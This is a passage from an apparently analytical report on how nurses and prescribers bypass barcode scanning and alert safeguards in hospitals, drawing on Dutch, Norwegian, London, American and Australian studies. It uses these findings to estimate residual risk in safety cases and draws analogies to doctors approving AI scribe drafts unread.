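- Workarounds in scanning the drug accounted for 400 (11%). They included scanning drugs for several patients at once and ignoring alerts.

The other 909 fell outside these three groups. Procedural workarounds come to about 23% of all the doses the students watched.

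Norwegian researchers found similar rates, although they used a different measure. Mulac, Mathiesen and colleagues (2021), in *Barcode medication administration technology use in hospital practice*, observed 44 nurses giving 884 drugs to 213 patients on two wards of a 700-bed hospital between October 2019 and January 2020. They counted the patients affected by "policy deviations", meaning any act of dispensing or giving a drug that went against hospital policy.

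Deviations in the use of the scanner affected 140 patients (66%) when nurses put the drugs into each patient's drawer on the cart, and 152 (71%) when they gave the drugs. For some of those 152 patients, the nurse used the scanner correctly but something still went wrong. The researchers also recorded breaches of other policies, including simple mistakes such as a wrong dose in the drawer, which affected 30 patients.

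Nurses scanned 625 of the 884 drugs (71%) and the wristbands of 170 of the 213 patients (80%). Mulac and colleagues compare these rates with a usual target of 95% for both, and with the results of *An Evaluation of the Impact of Barcode Patient and Medication Scanning* (Barakat and Franklin, 2020). In that study, nurses on a surgical ward in a British hospital scanned 83% of drugs and verified the identity of every patient. The sample was smaller, but the result shows that a low scan rate is not inevitable.

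### Scan rates on five London wards

Electronic records can cover far more doses than the few thousand that observers can watch. *Barcode medication administration system use and safety implications* (Williams et al., 2025) uses electronic records of 613,868 doses from five wards of a London hospital trust between April 2019 and July 2020. The trust had introduced barcode scanning in March 2019. For each dose, the researchers checked whether the nurse had scanned the drug and whether the nurse had scanned the patient. One researcher also watched nurses at work in eight clinical areas, most of which were not among the five wards.

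Scanning rates varied widely between wards. On an acute medical ward, nurses scanned 5.6% of drugs and 4.6% of patients. On one urology ward they scanned 67% of drugs and 89% of patients, and on another they scanned 45% of drugs. Nurses on two wards for neurology and neurosurgery gave similar numbers of doses a day, but scanned 44.2% of drugs on one ward and 7% on the other.

The acute ward was also the busiest and gave 40% of all doses in the study. Across the five wards, staff therefore scanned the drug for only about a quarter of doses. An unweighted average of the five wards' rates would be about a third, which overstates the protection a typical dose received.

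Scanning declined over the 16 months on four of the five wards. It fell from around 25% to around 5% on the acute ward, and to around 10% on one neurology ward. Both urology wards started above 50% and fell by half. Scanning did not decline on the other neurology ward, where a senior nurse ran a campaign to promote it. The COVID-19 pandemic began during the study and probably contributed to the decline, for instance by making it harder to take scanners into isolation rooms.

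### Overridden alerts in prescribing

Prescribing software also raises alerts, for instance when a new drug could interact with one the patient already takes. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of these alerts and found that prescribers overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of them.

An override is often the right decision. The patient may have taken the drug before without a reaction, or the allergy on file may be a mistake. A doctor may also know about an interaction, judge that the benefit is worth the risk and plan to monitor the patient. In some studies, pharmacists, doctors and other reviewers checked overrides against guidelines and patients' charts. The share of overrides they judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100% across these studies.

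Two of the studies in the review show why the override rate can be a misleading measure of carelessness. In the study by Straichman and colleagues, prescribers overrode 96.2% of alerts, but reviewers judged 84.5% of the overrides appropriate, so inappropriate overrides came to about 15% of all alerts. In Cho and colleagues' study of alerts about drug doses for patients with kidney problems, prescribers overrode 78.2% of alerts, but only 29.4% of the overrides were appropriate, so inappropriate overrides came to about 55% of all alerts. Each study set its own criteria for an appropriate override, however, so part of the gap may come from stricter reviewers in the second study.

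### Why the figures differ

| Study | How the researchers measured | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koppel and colleagues | Override logs, four American hospitals | Doses for which the nurse overrode the system | 10.3% of 307,698 |
| van der Veen and colleagues | Observers, four Dutch hospitals | Doses with at least one workaround | 62.7% of 5,793 |
| Mulac and colleagues | Observers, two Norwegian wards | Patients affected by at least one policy deviation in scanning | 66% of 213 at dispensing, 71% when nurses gave the drugs |
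| Williams and colleagues | Scan records, five London wards | Doses for which the nurse did not scan the drug | 33% to 94%, depending on the ward |
| Poly and colleagues | Review of 23 studies of prescribing software | Alerts that prescribers overrode | 46.2% to 96.2% |

The Dutch students judged each nurse by the ward's own procedures, which varied. When a patient was due several tablets of the same drug, two of the hospitals told nurses to scan one and enter the number by hand, while a third told them to scan every tablet. Scanning one tablet and typing "4" therefore counted as a workaround only at the third hospital. A hospital could reduce its count of workarounds by rewriting the procedure, even if its nurses did nothing differently.

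Whether an act counts as a workaround can also depend on the person's reasons, which a log of scans does not record. For their 2013 review, Debono and colleagues sometimes had to look up why nurses had done something before they could classify it. They counted skipping the wristband check as a workaround when the time the check took was an obstacle to giving the drug.

The scanning rate depends on whether drugs without a barcode are counted. The Norwegian nurses scanned 71% of all drugs but 91% of those with a barcode, because 196 of the 884 drugs had none. Both wards scanned about 70% of all their drugs, but one scanned 86% of those with a barcode and the other scanned 97%. Their overall rates were similar because a larger share of the second ward's drugs had no barcode.

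The 91% figure is a fairer measure of how well nurses followed the procedure, because even a careful nurse can't scan a drug that has no barcode. But that drug still goes unchecked, so the 71% figure is more useful for a safety case. It is closer to the safeguard's coverage, which is the share of actual uses in which the safeguard works as assumed.

Counting patients instead of doses also raises the figure. If each patient received four drugs, roughly the average in the Norwegian study, and nurses skipped the scan for a quarter of drugs at random, 68% of patients (1 − 0.75⁴) would have at least one unscanned drug. The real effect is smaller because a nurse who leaves the scanner in the corridor will skip every scan for that patient.

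The gap between the 10.3% for American nurses and the 96.2% at the top of the range for prescribers is also largely due to different denominators. The first is a share of all doses, most of which raised no alert, and the second is a share of alerts. A rough calculation gives a more comparable figure for the American nurses. In December 2005, they overrode the system about 84 times for every thousand drug or patient scans they were due to make. Over a later year, they changed what they were doing after an alert nearly four times per thousand. They therefore overrode the system in about 95% of the cases where they did one or the other.

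On the four London wards where scan rates later fell, staff scanned at rates of 25% to more than 50% in the first weeks after the system was introduced. Sixteen months later, the rates were half that or less. A trial during a new system's first weeks could therefore greatly overstate a safeguard's coverage a year later. The Dutch hospitals had used their systems for two to eight years when the students arrived, so their figures describe settled habits. The American logs cover only one month, so they cannot show a trend.

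### What logs and stated reasons miss

Only three of the 15 American workaround types appeared in the override logs. Several of the others look like compliance in the logs, as the taped barcode does. If a second nurse confirms a high-risk drug without looking at it, the system records a confirmation. If someone has turned off the sound, the log can contain an alert that nobody heard. If managers press staff to raise the scan rate, staff might scan more taped copies, and the log would show an improvement.

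The reasons staff enter for skipping a scan are also poor evidence of why they skipped it. The London system required nurses to choose a reason from a menu whenever they did not scan. On four of the five wards, the reason nurses most often chose for not scanning a drug was an unreadable barcode, which was also the first item on the menu. It accounted for 44% to 75% of the reasons given. In the busier areas, the observer saw nurses bypass the prompt without trying to scan. Some barcodes were unreadable, but the records cannot show how many. A hospital that took the recorded reasons at face value might buy better labels and find that the scan rate barely changed.

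The American logs have a similar problem. For 24,620 of the drug overrides, the only recorded reason was that the barcode would not scan, which could mean either a torn label or a broken scanner. Just three drug overrides that month had a reason such as "no need to scan". Nurses may have thought so more often, but few people would write it in a permanent record under their own name.

Interviews can also miss workarounds. Debono, Greenfield and colleagues (2025), in *I know I shouldn't but …*, observed nurses over 91 shifts at two Australian hospitals that used electronic medication records. Some nurses denied using or tolerating workarounds, although the researchers routinely saw them. Nurses signed for drugs before giving them. Some drugs required two nurses to go to the bedside together, but the second nurse sometimes signed while the first was still preparing the drug and never went. Nurses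 also marked overdue drugs as "delayed", which removed the warning from the screen. The first two workarounds would leave the same record as following the procedure.

Observers can see departures from procedure, but their presence changes how staff behave. Some of the Norwegian nurses said they were scanning because someone was watching, and one admitted to not using the system regularly. The usual scan rate on those wards was therefore probably below 71%. The cover story in the Dutch study should have reduced this effect, though the students may still have missed some workarounds. Both studies more likely undercounted departures than overcounted them.

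Logs are better suited to following a trend across thousands of doses, and observers to finding out whether staff did the check properly when a scan was recorded. *Impact of barcode medication administration on patient safety in UK hospital settings* (2025), the protocol for a study at three English hospital trusts, combines observation with alert data and interviews. A hospital that wanted to know whether doctors read an AI scribe's drafts would need a similar combination, because its software could record that a doctor had opened a draft and clicked "approve", but not whether the doctor had read it.

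## Why staff bypass rules

A habit such as scanning a taped copy of a patient's barcode tends to develop in this order:

1. A nurse has a goal, such as giving a patient a tablet due at nine o'clock.
2. An obstacle gets in the way. The wristband is wet and will not scan.
3. The nurse finds a cheaper route. A spare copy of the barcode scans at once, and the computer accepts it.
4. Nobody sees any harm.
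5. The nurse does it again, and after a while uses the copy even when the wristband would scan.
6. Colleagues pick up the habit, and new staff learn it as normal practice.

The nurse sees no harm and concludes that the copy is safe. At the rate Koppel and colleagues reported, a nurse could skip about 250 scans before missing a useful alert. Even then, the nurse might never learn of the mistake, having skipped the scan that would have revealed it. A doctor who files an AI scribe's drafts unread would get the same reassurance if most of them were accurate.

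According to *Workarounds as Generative Mechanisms*, habits can then spread when co-workers see a workaround or hear about it, and some workarounds eventually become official procedure. Researchers disagree more about what starts this process and what keeps it going.

### Choosing a way round an obstacle

Alter (2014), in *Theory of Workarounds*, drew on more than 300 articles to explain how workarounds arise in any kind of organisation. A workaround requires an established procedure, a goal, an apparent obstacle to that goal, and the ability to devise and carry out a way round it. One hotel chain limited email attachments on its staff network to 2 or 4 MB. Staff secretly used the faster guest network when they needed to reach customers, and one marketing manager paid for a private connection at home with the boss's tacit support.

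A workaround may serve a goal other than the organisation's. Alter's theory covers workarounds that are ethical, questionable or fraudulent, and Alter concedes that the line between a workaround and misconduct is sometimes unclear. Some workarounds last only until the obstacle goes away, while others become routine for years.

Lee, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Making AI Functional with Workarounds*, trace the stages of Alter's theory through a university project. One of them wanted non-technical colleagues to be able to ask Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, questions about a log of staff development spending. The log was on track to grow by more than 35,000 rows a year for a single faculty, too many for the model to process at once. The researcher saw the need for a workaround, thought of condensing the data first, and wrote a program to do it. The assistant then worked, but it depended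 on a program that nobody had officially approved. This is one researcher's account of their own project, so it illustrates the theory but does not test it.

The theory also shares a problem with the literature it draws on. *Conceptualizing Workarounds* (Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk, 2019) found that researchers have used "workaround" for different kinds of behaviour, and argued that this casts doubt on some of the theoretical conclusions.

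### Why the obstacle stays

Alter's theory explains why a nurse works around a torn wristband, but not why the hospital keeps issuing wristbands that tear. In *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, Tucker and Edmondson (2003) studied what nurses do after meeting an obstacle. They observed 26 nurses for 239 hours at nine hospitals, eight of them chosen for their reputation for good nursing.

The nurses ran into 166 problems, such as missing drugs, broken equipment and wrong information. For 93% of them, the nurse found a way to keep caring for the patient but did nothing about the cause. The other 7% includes cases where the nurse did no more than mention the problem to someone who could look into it. One night nurse ran out of clean linen and took some from another ward, with extra sets for colleagues. Her patients got clean beds, but the other ward had less linen and the supply problem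 remained.

A nurse who works around an unreadable barcode without getting it fixed leaves the problem for the next nurse. Unlike borrowing linen, this workaround also bypasses a safety check.

Tucker and Edmondson rejected the idea that the nurses were lazy or incompetent. Nine in ten of the nurses they watched for a whole shift stayed on afterwards without pay, for 45 minutes on average. Tucker and Edmondson blamed three policies that hospitals usually regard as strengths. Hospitals train nurses to take personal responsibility for problems, which encourages them to solve each one alone. They staff wards so tightly that nobody has time to look for causes. They also "empower" nurses by withdrawing managers from daily work, although managers are often the only people who can settle a problem with the pharmacy or the laundry.

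These policies contribute to a cycle in which the same obstacles keep returning. A quick fix removes the obstacle for the moment, but it takes time, and nurses spent an average of 33 minutes of an eight-hour shift coping with such failures. Quick fixes are also satisfying, and seven of the nine nurses who discussed this in interviews felt gratified when they worked around a problem. A nurse who is short of time and pleased with the fix has little reason to pursue the cause, so the obstacle comes back. Over the years the effort wears nurses out, and they pursue causes even less.

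To a manager, this can look like a ward without problems. In the interviews, 70% of nurses believed their manager expected them to deal with daily disruptions on their own. Tucker and Edmondson warn that when managers hear nothing about failures, it is more likely because the managers are absent or unreceptive than because nothing is failing. A hospital that introduced an AI scribe and heard no complaints about the rule to check every draft would therefore have little evidence that doctors found the rule workable.

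### Drift towards the limit of safety

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, explained why staff bypass rules even when no particular obstacle stands in their way. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he described work as bounded by three limits: bankruptcy of the organisation, unacceptable workload, and accidents. Managers press for lower costs and staff look for ways to save effort, and both pressures push everyday practice towards the point where accidents happen. People seldom know exactly where that point is, particularly in a system with several safeguards, because one short cut does no harm as long as the other safeguards hold.

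The French safety researcher René Amalberti paid more attention to why organisations put up with this. *Modelling border-line tolerated conditions of use* (Polet, Vanderhaegen and Amalberti, 2003) describes work that goes beyond official limits but that the organisation tolerates because it brings benefits, such as higher output. Over time, staff and their managers come to share an unwritten limit that is looser than the written one. Koppel and colleagues cite both Rasmussen and Amalberti in arguing that repeating the rules, or adding more, may not reduce workarounds.

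The accounts differ over what would happen if a hospital bought wristbands that always scanned. Alter's theory suggests that nurses would have less reason to use the taped copy. Tucker and Edmondson would agree, but would expect hospitals to buy the wristbands only if nurses reported the problem and managers acted on it. On Rasmussen's account, some nurses would keep using the copy because it is still quicker than walking to the bed, and the ward might have come to rely on the time it saves. Amalberti's work raises the question of whether managers also benefit from the workaround and would rather not know about it.

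They also disagree about how deliberate the process is. Alter describes a person who considers the options and picks one, whereas in Rasmussen's model nobody decides to move the ward closer to an accident. The gradual decline in scanning on the London wards looks more like drift, but the evidence is inconclusive because the pandemic created real obstacles for the nurses during the same period.

### Thirty-one causes

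Koppel and colleagues identified 31 probable causes of the workarounds at the American hospitals they studied and sorted them into five groups. The last column of the table shows the largest counts for each group in the override logs for December 2005.

| Group | Number of causes | Examples | Largest counts in the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 11 | The cart does not fit into the patient's room; the beep for a wrong scan sounds like the beep for a good one | 24,620 drug overrides for unspecified scanning failure; 1,334 patient and 575 drug overrides for flat batteries and other equipment failure |
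| Task | 3 | Scanning takes longer than other methods; someone has thrown away the packaging | 1,385 drug overrides for unusual cases, such as a drug the patient brought from home |
| Organisation | 12 | There are too few staff; the pharmacy sends the wrong size of tablet | 5,062 drug overrides for missing or unreadable drug barcodes; 3,631 patient overrides for missing or unreadable wristbands |
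| Patient | 2 | The patient is asleep or agitated; sterile drapes cover the wristband | 98 patient overrides because of what the patient was doing |
| Environment | 3 | The insulin is in a refrigerator far from the scanner; noise drowns out the alarm | 373 patient overrides in places where the system would not work |

The counts overlap, so they cannot be added, and they show only the reasons staff entered. Technology appears to dominate mainly because of the entry for unspecified scanning failure, which covers more than three quarters of the drug overrides. That entry may include many torn labels that belong under organisation.

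Wristband problems account for about 60% of the 6,035 patient overrides. Koppel and colleagues classify missing wristbands and barcodes as organisational causes, because supplying them is the hospital's job. Sometimes the hospital's remedies made things worse. Some drug barcodes would not scan because a label reminding staff to scan them covered the code. Staff who had dealt with flat batteries began charging them continually. This made the batteries fail sooner, and one hospital system had to replace them all.

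Some causes don't appear in the logs. Nurses said in interviews that they were too short-staffed to scan everything, but the logs don't show how often this happened, or how many nurses trusted the system so much that they stopped reading labels.

Most workarounds had several causes. Giving a drug without scanning it had 19 of the 31 causes, so a hospital that replaced every unreadable barcode would still have the other 18. Technology and organisation each contributed to all 15 types of workaround, tasks to 14, and patients and the environment to seven each.

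Later research has found similar obstacles elsewhere. Kuitunen, Laakkonen and colleagues (2025), in *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, reviewed 11 studies from six countries. All 11 studies reported barriers to using barcode systems as intended. Besides those on Koppel's list, the barriers included repeated logins, a shortage of devices and false alerts. In eight of the studies, staff responded with workarounds.

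### Which factors went with workarounds in Dutch hospitals

Van der Veen and colleagues used the students' observations at the four Dutch hospitals to test how strongly several possible risk factors were associated with workarounds, and reported the results as odds ratios. The odds of a workaround are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. An odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another, so a ratio of 1 means no difference.

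The ratios below are adjusted for the other factors. A ratio's 95% confidence interval is the range of values reasonably compatible with the data. If that range includes 1, the study found no clear association.

| Factor | Compared with | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six or more patients per nurse | Five or fewer | 5.61 | 2.90–10.83 |
| Evening round (6–10 p.m.) | Morning round (6–10 a.m.) | 3.60 | 2.11–6.14 |
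| Monday | Sunday | 2.59 | 1.51–4.44 |
| Saturday | Sunday | 2.24 | 1.31–3.84 |
| Wednesday | Sunday | 1.92 | 1.20–3.07 |
| Afternoon round (2–6 p.m.) | Morning round | 1.60 | 1.05–2.45 |
| Rarely used classes of drug | Drugs for digestion and metabolism | 1.49 | 1.05–2.11 |
| Drugs not taken by mouth | Drugs taken by mouth | 1.28 | 1.05–1.57 |
| Fewer than 99% of drugs barcoded | 99% or more | 1.22 | 0.47–3.15 |
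| Nurse with two or more years' experience | Less than two years | 1.03 | 0.60–1.76 |
| Three or more drugs for the patient | One drug | 0.96 | 0.66–1.41 |

Workarounds were most strongly associated with the number of patients per nurse. Before adjustment, nurses used a workaround for 85% of doses when there were six or more patients per nurse and for 45% when there were five or fewer, which is nearly twice as often. The odds ratio of 5.61 does not mean that workarounds were 5.61 times as common.

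Van der Veen and colleagues think busy nurses save time by leaving out steps such as scanning. This is plausible, but the study cannot prove it. Two of the hospitals averaged four or five patients per nurse, the other two averaged six or seven, and each hospital had its own software. Some of the apparent effect of workload may therefore come from other differences between the hospitals. The analysis allowed for differences between wards and between nurses, which should reduce this problem but may not remove it.

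Other results fit the workload explanation less well. The number of drugs a patient was due made no clear difference. Van der Veen and colleagues contrast busy weekdays with quiet Sundays, but Saturday had a higher ratio than Wednesday, and Tuesday, Thursday and Friday did not differ clearly from Sunday. The result also depends heavily on the adjustment for other factors. Before adjustment, the share of doses with a workaround was higher on Sunday (70%) than on Saturday (55%).

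The finding about drugs not taken by mouth has a more practical explanation. Patients often use their own creams and inhalers, so the nurse may forget to scan these products. When a nurse mixes a powdered drug into an infusion bag, the bag may lack a barcode even if the vial has one.

Ward type and the patient's age and sex showed no clear association with workarounds. Neither did the share of drugs with a barcode, which seems to count against the view that obstacles cause workarounds. However, the study compared hospitals where nearly all drugs had a barcode with hospitals where slightly fewer did, and the confidence interval is wide enough to include a large effect in either direction.

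The result for experience is similarly imprecise, because a two-year cut-off groups nurses in their third year of work with those in their thirtieth. Still, it doesn't support the idea that workarounds are mainly a beginner's problem. The Harvard Gazette (2002) reported that the most experienced nurses in Tucker's research were especially good at getting past small problems but, like other nurses, rarely dealt with the causes.

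### Nurses' own reasons

The nurses Debono and colleagues studied at two Australian hospitals wanted to be "good nurses", which to them meant being efficient, safe, attentive to patients and helpful to colleagues. The rules sometimes made these aims conflict. When a patient was in isolation with an infection, the procedure required the nurse to take the computer cart to the bedside. Many left it at the door to avoid spreading the infection, and accepted a higher risk of a drug error. To reduce that risk, they needed further workarounds, such as writing drug names on paper, labelling the cups, or having a colleague read out the record from the doorway.

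The most common complaint was about time. One nurse claimed that if two nurses went to the bedside for every intravenous drug, patients would die waiting for their medicines. This nurse sometimes skipped the check, but always took a second nurse along for the most complex or dangerous drugs.

The software's design affected how strongly nurses felt this pressure. At one hospital, a warning about overdue drugs appeared next to the patient's name, where colleagues could easily work out which nurse was responsible. Nurses there took the warning as a sign of personal failure and worried about seeming lazy or unable to cope. At the other hospital, the warning appeared only when someone opened the patient's record, and a team shared responsibility for the patients. Nurses there generally treated it as a useful reminder. The hospitals differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests that a feature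 meant to improve safety can give staff a reason to cut corners.

Ward norms also influenced whether nurses used workarounds. Some wards disapproved of them, while others admired the speed they allowed. A nurse who moved between wards said that "you play by their rules". Another nurse was pleased when a colleague signed as a witness without coming to the bedside, because it showed trust, and insisting on the full check in that setting could look like an insult.

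For *Nurses’ perspectives on workarounds in clinical practice*, Bianchi and Ghirotto (2021) interviewed 16 nurses at a Swiss hospital. The nurses described their real profession as what they did in the time they saved by not following procedures. One said of a skipped step that "thirty seconds seems nothing, but it's a lot of time". They decided which steps to skip partly by the likely consequences. One doubted, for instance, that failing to disinfect hands after touching each meal tray could do serious harm. They felt less responsible for departing from a procedure when colleagues on the shift had agreed to it, which helps explain how one person's habit becomes a group's habit.

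Several of the Swiss nurses felt that experience had taught them which steps they could safely leave out, but one had become more careful after making mistakes. Opposing effects like these could be one reason why the Dutch study found no overall association with experience.

These accounts come from nurses explaining their own conduct, and people tend to give reasons that make them look good. Many of the nurses described guilt and anxiety, which makes their accounts more convincing. But neither study measured what happened to the patients.

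### Violation or competent adaptation

According to Bianchi and Ghirotto, regulators see a workaround as a violation of a procedure that may have been there to prevent harm. The opposing view is that care is too unpredictable for any procedure to cover, and that patients are safe partly because staff adapt. Debono and colleagues use the common labels "Safety-I" for treating departures from procedure as threats and "Safety-II" for studying how people adapt successfully. The two approaches have different implications for training and discipline.

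Training staff in the rules and punishing those who break them should reduce workarounds if workarounds are mainly violations. Training can help where people do not know the rule. Koppel and colleagues found that some nurses, particularly agency staff and those who had moved between units, were unaware of hospital policies, and that others did not know which of several barcodes to scan. But the Australian nurses often introduced a workaround with the words "I know I shouldn't but", so they would learn nothing new from more training in the rule.

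If workarounds are mainly adaptations, such lessons will achieve little until the hospital removes the obstacle. Training should instead teach people to recognise when a departure is justified and what risk it adds. Debono and colleagues recommend preparing student nurses for this before they graduate. Discipline would probably lead staff to hide workarounds, so a hospital that punished more people might hear of fewer even if its nurses used just as many. The Australian nurses already spoke about workarounds in hushed voices. They believed that managers ignored workarounds as long as nothing went wrong and would blame the nurse if something did.

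The evidence favours the second view on discipline, but it does not show that nurses judge the risks well. A well-meaning nurse can still miss that one of four similar packets holds the wrong drug. Alter points out that a workaround is more likely to create new problems if the person using it does not understand why the procedure exists.

The purpose of a workaround may be a better guide than either label. Debono and colleagues cite research by Tucker and others (2020) suggesting that workarounds can lead to better results for patients when staff use them to get past a failure in the hospital's operations, but are associated with worse results when staff use them to avoid a process. Leaving the cart outside an isolation room is closer to the first kind, and scanning one packet four times to save trouble is closer to the second.

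Under Just Culture, an approach Kuitunen and colleagues use in their review, managers respond differently to human error, at-risk behaviour and recklessness. Most workarounds would count as at-risk behaviour, for which the recommended response is to remove the obstacles to the safe choice, stop rewarding the risky one, and coach people to see the danger. Koppel and colleagues also prefer coaching to punishment, and add that following a policy should almost always be easier than working around it.

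Debono and colleagues propose sorting hospital policies by colour. Staff could work around a green policy when this helped the patient, and an orange one with a senior colleague's guidance, but never a red one. This would give safety case writers a clearer idea of which checks the hospital expects staff to keep under pressure. The scheme would work only if nurses felt safe asking a senior colleague about a workaround, but many nurses in the study were afraid to admit to one.

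## What fails when a prescribed step is skipped

A hospital that sorts its policies into red, orange and green has to know how much protection each step provides. The most direct evidence for the barcode scan comes from the four Dutch hospitals, where the students who recorded nurses' workarounds also recorded medication errors.

### Errors at the Dutch hospitals

Van der Veen and colleagues (2018) found that the odds of an error were about three times as high when the nurse used a workaround (adjusted odds ratio 3.06, 95% confidence interval 2.49 to 3.78).

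Tripling the odds of an error roughly triples the error rate only when errors are rare. If 5% of doses without a workaround contained an error, an odds ratio of 3.06 would imply errors in about 14% of doses with a workaround. Hospital error rates can be much higher than 5%, and *Information technology and medication safety* (Van der Veen, 2018) gives about 19% of opportunities for error as typical. With that baseline, the same odds ratio implies about 42%, a little more than double.

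Of the errors, 78% were omissions, where the patient did not get a prescribed drug. Another 8% were drugs that nobody had ordered, and 6% were wrong doses. The scanner is best at catching the last two kinds because it compares a packet with an order. If the nurse never picks up the packet, there is nothing to compare. A workaround can still lead to an omission. A nurse who leaves tablets beside a sleeping patient and records them as given may clear the dose from the list, so nobody has a reason to check whether the patient took them.

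Most of these errors were probably minor. The students had instructions to step in if they saw a potentially serious error, and in 5,793 doses they never had to. According to van der Veen, British research found that between 0.6% and 21% of the administration errors that reach patients cause harm.

The study does not prove that the workarounds caused the errors. A nurse in a rush may skip the scan and also forget a tablet, in which case scanning might not have prevented the omission. Van der Veen and colleagues planned in the study's protocol to adjust for the hospital, type of ward, day, time of round, class of drug, number of drugs and route. They did not list the number of patients per nurse, which later turned out to be the strongest predictor of workarounds. Adjusting for the hospital would account for some of the variation in patients per nurse, but not for the difference between a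 quiet shift and a busy one.

An obstacle could also produce both the workaround and the error. If the pharmacy forgets to send a drug, the nurse can neither scan it nor give it. The definitions also overlap, because the study protocol defines an error as a dose that deviates from the prescription or from hospital policy and procedures, and a workaround as a departure from the ward's protocol. Where the students recorded one act as both, the association is true by definition.

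A laboratory experiment avoids some of these problems. For *The Impact of Workaround Difficulty on Frontline Employees' Response to Operational Failures*, Tucker (2016) asked hospital nurses to prepare drugs without telling them that two supplies were missing. *When do workarounds help or hurt patient outcomes?* (Tucker, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) describes one of the tasks, giving a simulated patient 8 units of insulin. The syringes at hand had the wrong markings for insulin. Nurses could walk to a distant store for the right syringe, or use the wrong one and convert the dose.

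In one set of conditions, 26% of the nurses did the conversion. Of those, 22% got it wrong and gave 80 units, ten times the prescribed dose. That was eight of the 137 nurses in the experiment. The overdoses came from a calculation that the proper syringe would have made unnecessary.

### What the London scanners caught

The mismatch alerts on the London wards give some idea of what patients lose when nurses don't scan. *Barcode medication administration system use and safety implications* analysed the alerts from four wards in September 2020. The table shows how often nurses changed what they were doing.

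| Type of alert | Alerts | Nurse changed action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient's wristband | 114 | 93 | 82% |
| Wrong patient's order | 13 | 6 | 46% |
| Discontinued or expired order | 117 | 31 | 27% |
| All other types | 342 | 86 | 25% |
| Total | 586 | 216 | 37% |

Nurses responded most often to the wristband alerts, and these are the alerts that a taped copy of the barcode prevents.

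The 216 changes overstate the number of errors the alerts prevented. Some alerts are false alarms. For example, the system may warn of a wrong drug when a nurse scans two 2.5 mg tablets for a 5 mg dose. Without an alert, nurses would still have caught some real mistakes before the patient took anything. But the count includes only mistakes that a scan could reveal, and staff on these wards left many drugs unscanned.

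The researchers left out the acute medical ward because nurses scanned so little there. A ward where nurses rarely scan produces almost no alerts, so a manager who looked only at the alert count might conclude that its nurses rarely made mistakes.

### Estimating the residual risk

To estimate the residual risk, a safety case has to allow for uses outside the prescribed procedure. Let *q* be the share of such uses. Let *e* be the safeguard's effectiveness, which is the share of errors that it stops when people follow the procedure. The hazard rate *h1* is the rate of errors that would occur in uses inside the procedure if there were no safeguard, and *h2* is the rate of errors in uses outside it. Then:

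residual risk = (1 − *q*) × *h1* × (1 − *e*) + *q* × *h2*

The first term is the risk from people who follow the procedure, and the second is the risk from everyone else. In the table, the safeguard stops 90% of errors (*e* = 0.9) and *h1* is 1, so a result of 1 means as many errors as with no safeguard.

| Situation | *q* | *h2* | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone follows the procedure, as the safety case assumed | 0 | – | 0.10 |
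| One use in ten falls outside it | 0.1 | 1 | 0.19 |
| One use in ten falls outside it, and those uses are three times as risky | 0.1 | 3 | 0.39 |
| Workarounds are as common as in the Dutch hospitals | 0.627 | 1 | 0.66 |
| As common as in the Dutch hospitals, but half the errors are still caught | 0.627 | 0.5 | 0.35 |

These figures are only illustrative, and the 90% is invented. A workaround also seldom removes all protection. For example, in the studies that Debono and colleagues reviewed in 2013, some nurses typed in the seven-digit number from a wristband that would not scan, which still identifies a patient to the computer.

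The Dutch results suggest a smaller effect than the fourth row of the table, where the risk rises by a factor of 6.6. If workarounds caused the whole association and multiplied the error rate by the odds ratio of 3.06, then with workarounds in 62.7% of doses, the hospitals would have had 0.373 + 0.627 × 3.06, or about 2.3 times as many errors as under full compliance. This estimate is an upper limit under that reasoning, because an odds ratio above 1 overstates the ratio between two rates. The difference from the table could mean that most workarounds left some protection in place, or that the scan stops far fewer than 90% of errors, which is plausible when most errors are omissions.

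If uses inside and outside the procedure are equally risky, the protection people get is the safeguard's effectiveness multiplied by the share of uses in which it operates. A check that stops 90% of errors in a trial but operates in only 37.3% of uses stops about 34% of errors overall.

By the same arithmetic, highly effective safeguards are especially sensitive to workarounds. With *e* at 0.9, bypassing one use in ten nearly doubles the risk. With *e* at 0.99, it raises the risk from 0.01 to about 0.11, eleven times what the safety case assumed. Improving the safeguard to 0.999 would lower the risk only to about 0.10, since nearly all of what remains comes from the bypassed uses. A developer who has to show that a very unlikely event will stay very unlikely therefore needs good evidence about coverage, which more laboratory tests will not provide.

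Workarounds damage a safety argument by reducing the share of uses that are checked. They may also be more common in the riskier uses, and they may leave records of checks that nobody did.

### Where bypasses cluster

In the table above, the risk rises from 0.19 to 0.39 when the bypassed uses are three times as dangerous as the rest, even though just as many people follow the procedure. A safety case that takes its value of *q* from an average across all uses would miss this increase.

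There is some evidence of such clustering. The Dutch nurses used more workarounds when they had more patients and on evening rounds. On the acute ward in London, the odds that a nurse would scan a drug were 4.5 times as high for tablets as for other forms, and less than a fifth as high for liquids. Nurses were least likely to scan products such as inhalers and ointments. *Barcode medication administration system use and safety implications* warns that this could add to the danger in critical care, on children's wards and after strokes, where patients often cannot swallow tablets. The acute ward, which had emergency patients and a high turnover, also had the lowest scan rate of the five wards.

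But nurses in London scanned time-critical drugs, such as insulin, about as often as others. Workarounds can also cluster where the risk is lower. Debono and colleagues report that nurses were more likely to scan a substitute wristband on long-term wards, where they knew the patients. Mistaking one patient for another is presumably less likely there, so *h2* might be lower than *h1*.

Both patterns are plausible for an AI scribe. Doctors might read the drafts of complicated consultations and skip the routine ones, which would make a low reading rate less alarming. Or they might skip whatever comes last in a long clinic, however complicated it is. Both patterns have the same *q*, so a hospital could tell them apart only by checking which drafts doctors leave unread.

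### Records of checks that nobody made

A safety case usually cites logs to show that its safeguards operate, so a workaround that produces a normal log entry both removes the check and falsifies the evidence. Suppose a ward's log shows scans for 95% of doses, but in one scan out of ten the nurse used a copy of the patient's barcode. The real coverage is then 85.5%. If a proper scan stops 90% of errors and a scan of a copy stops none, about 23% of errors get through, rather than the 14.5% calculated from the log.

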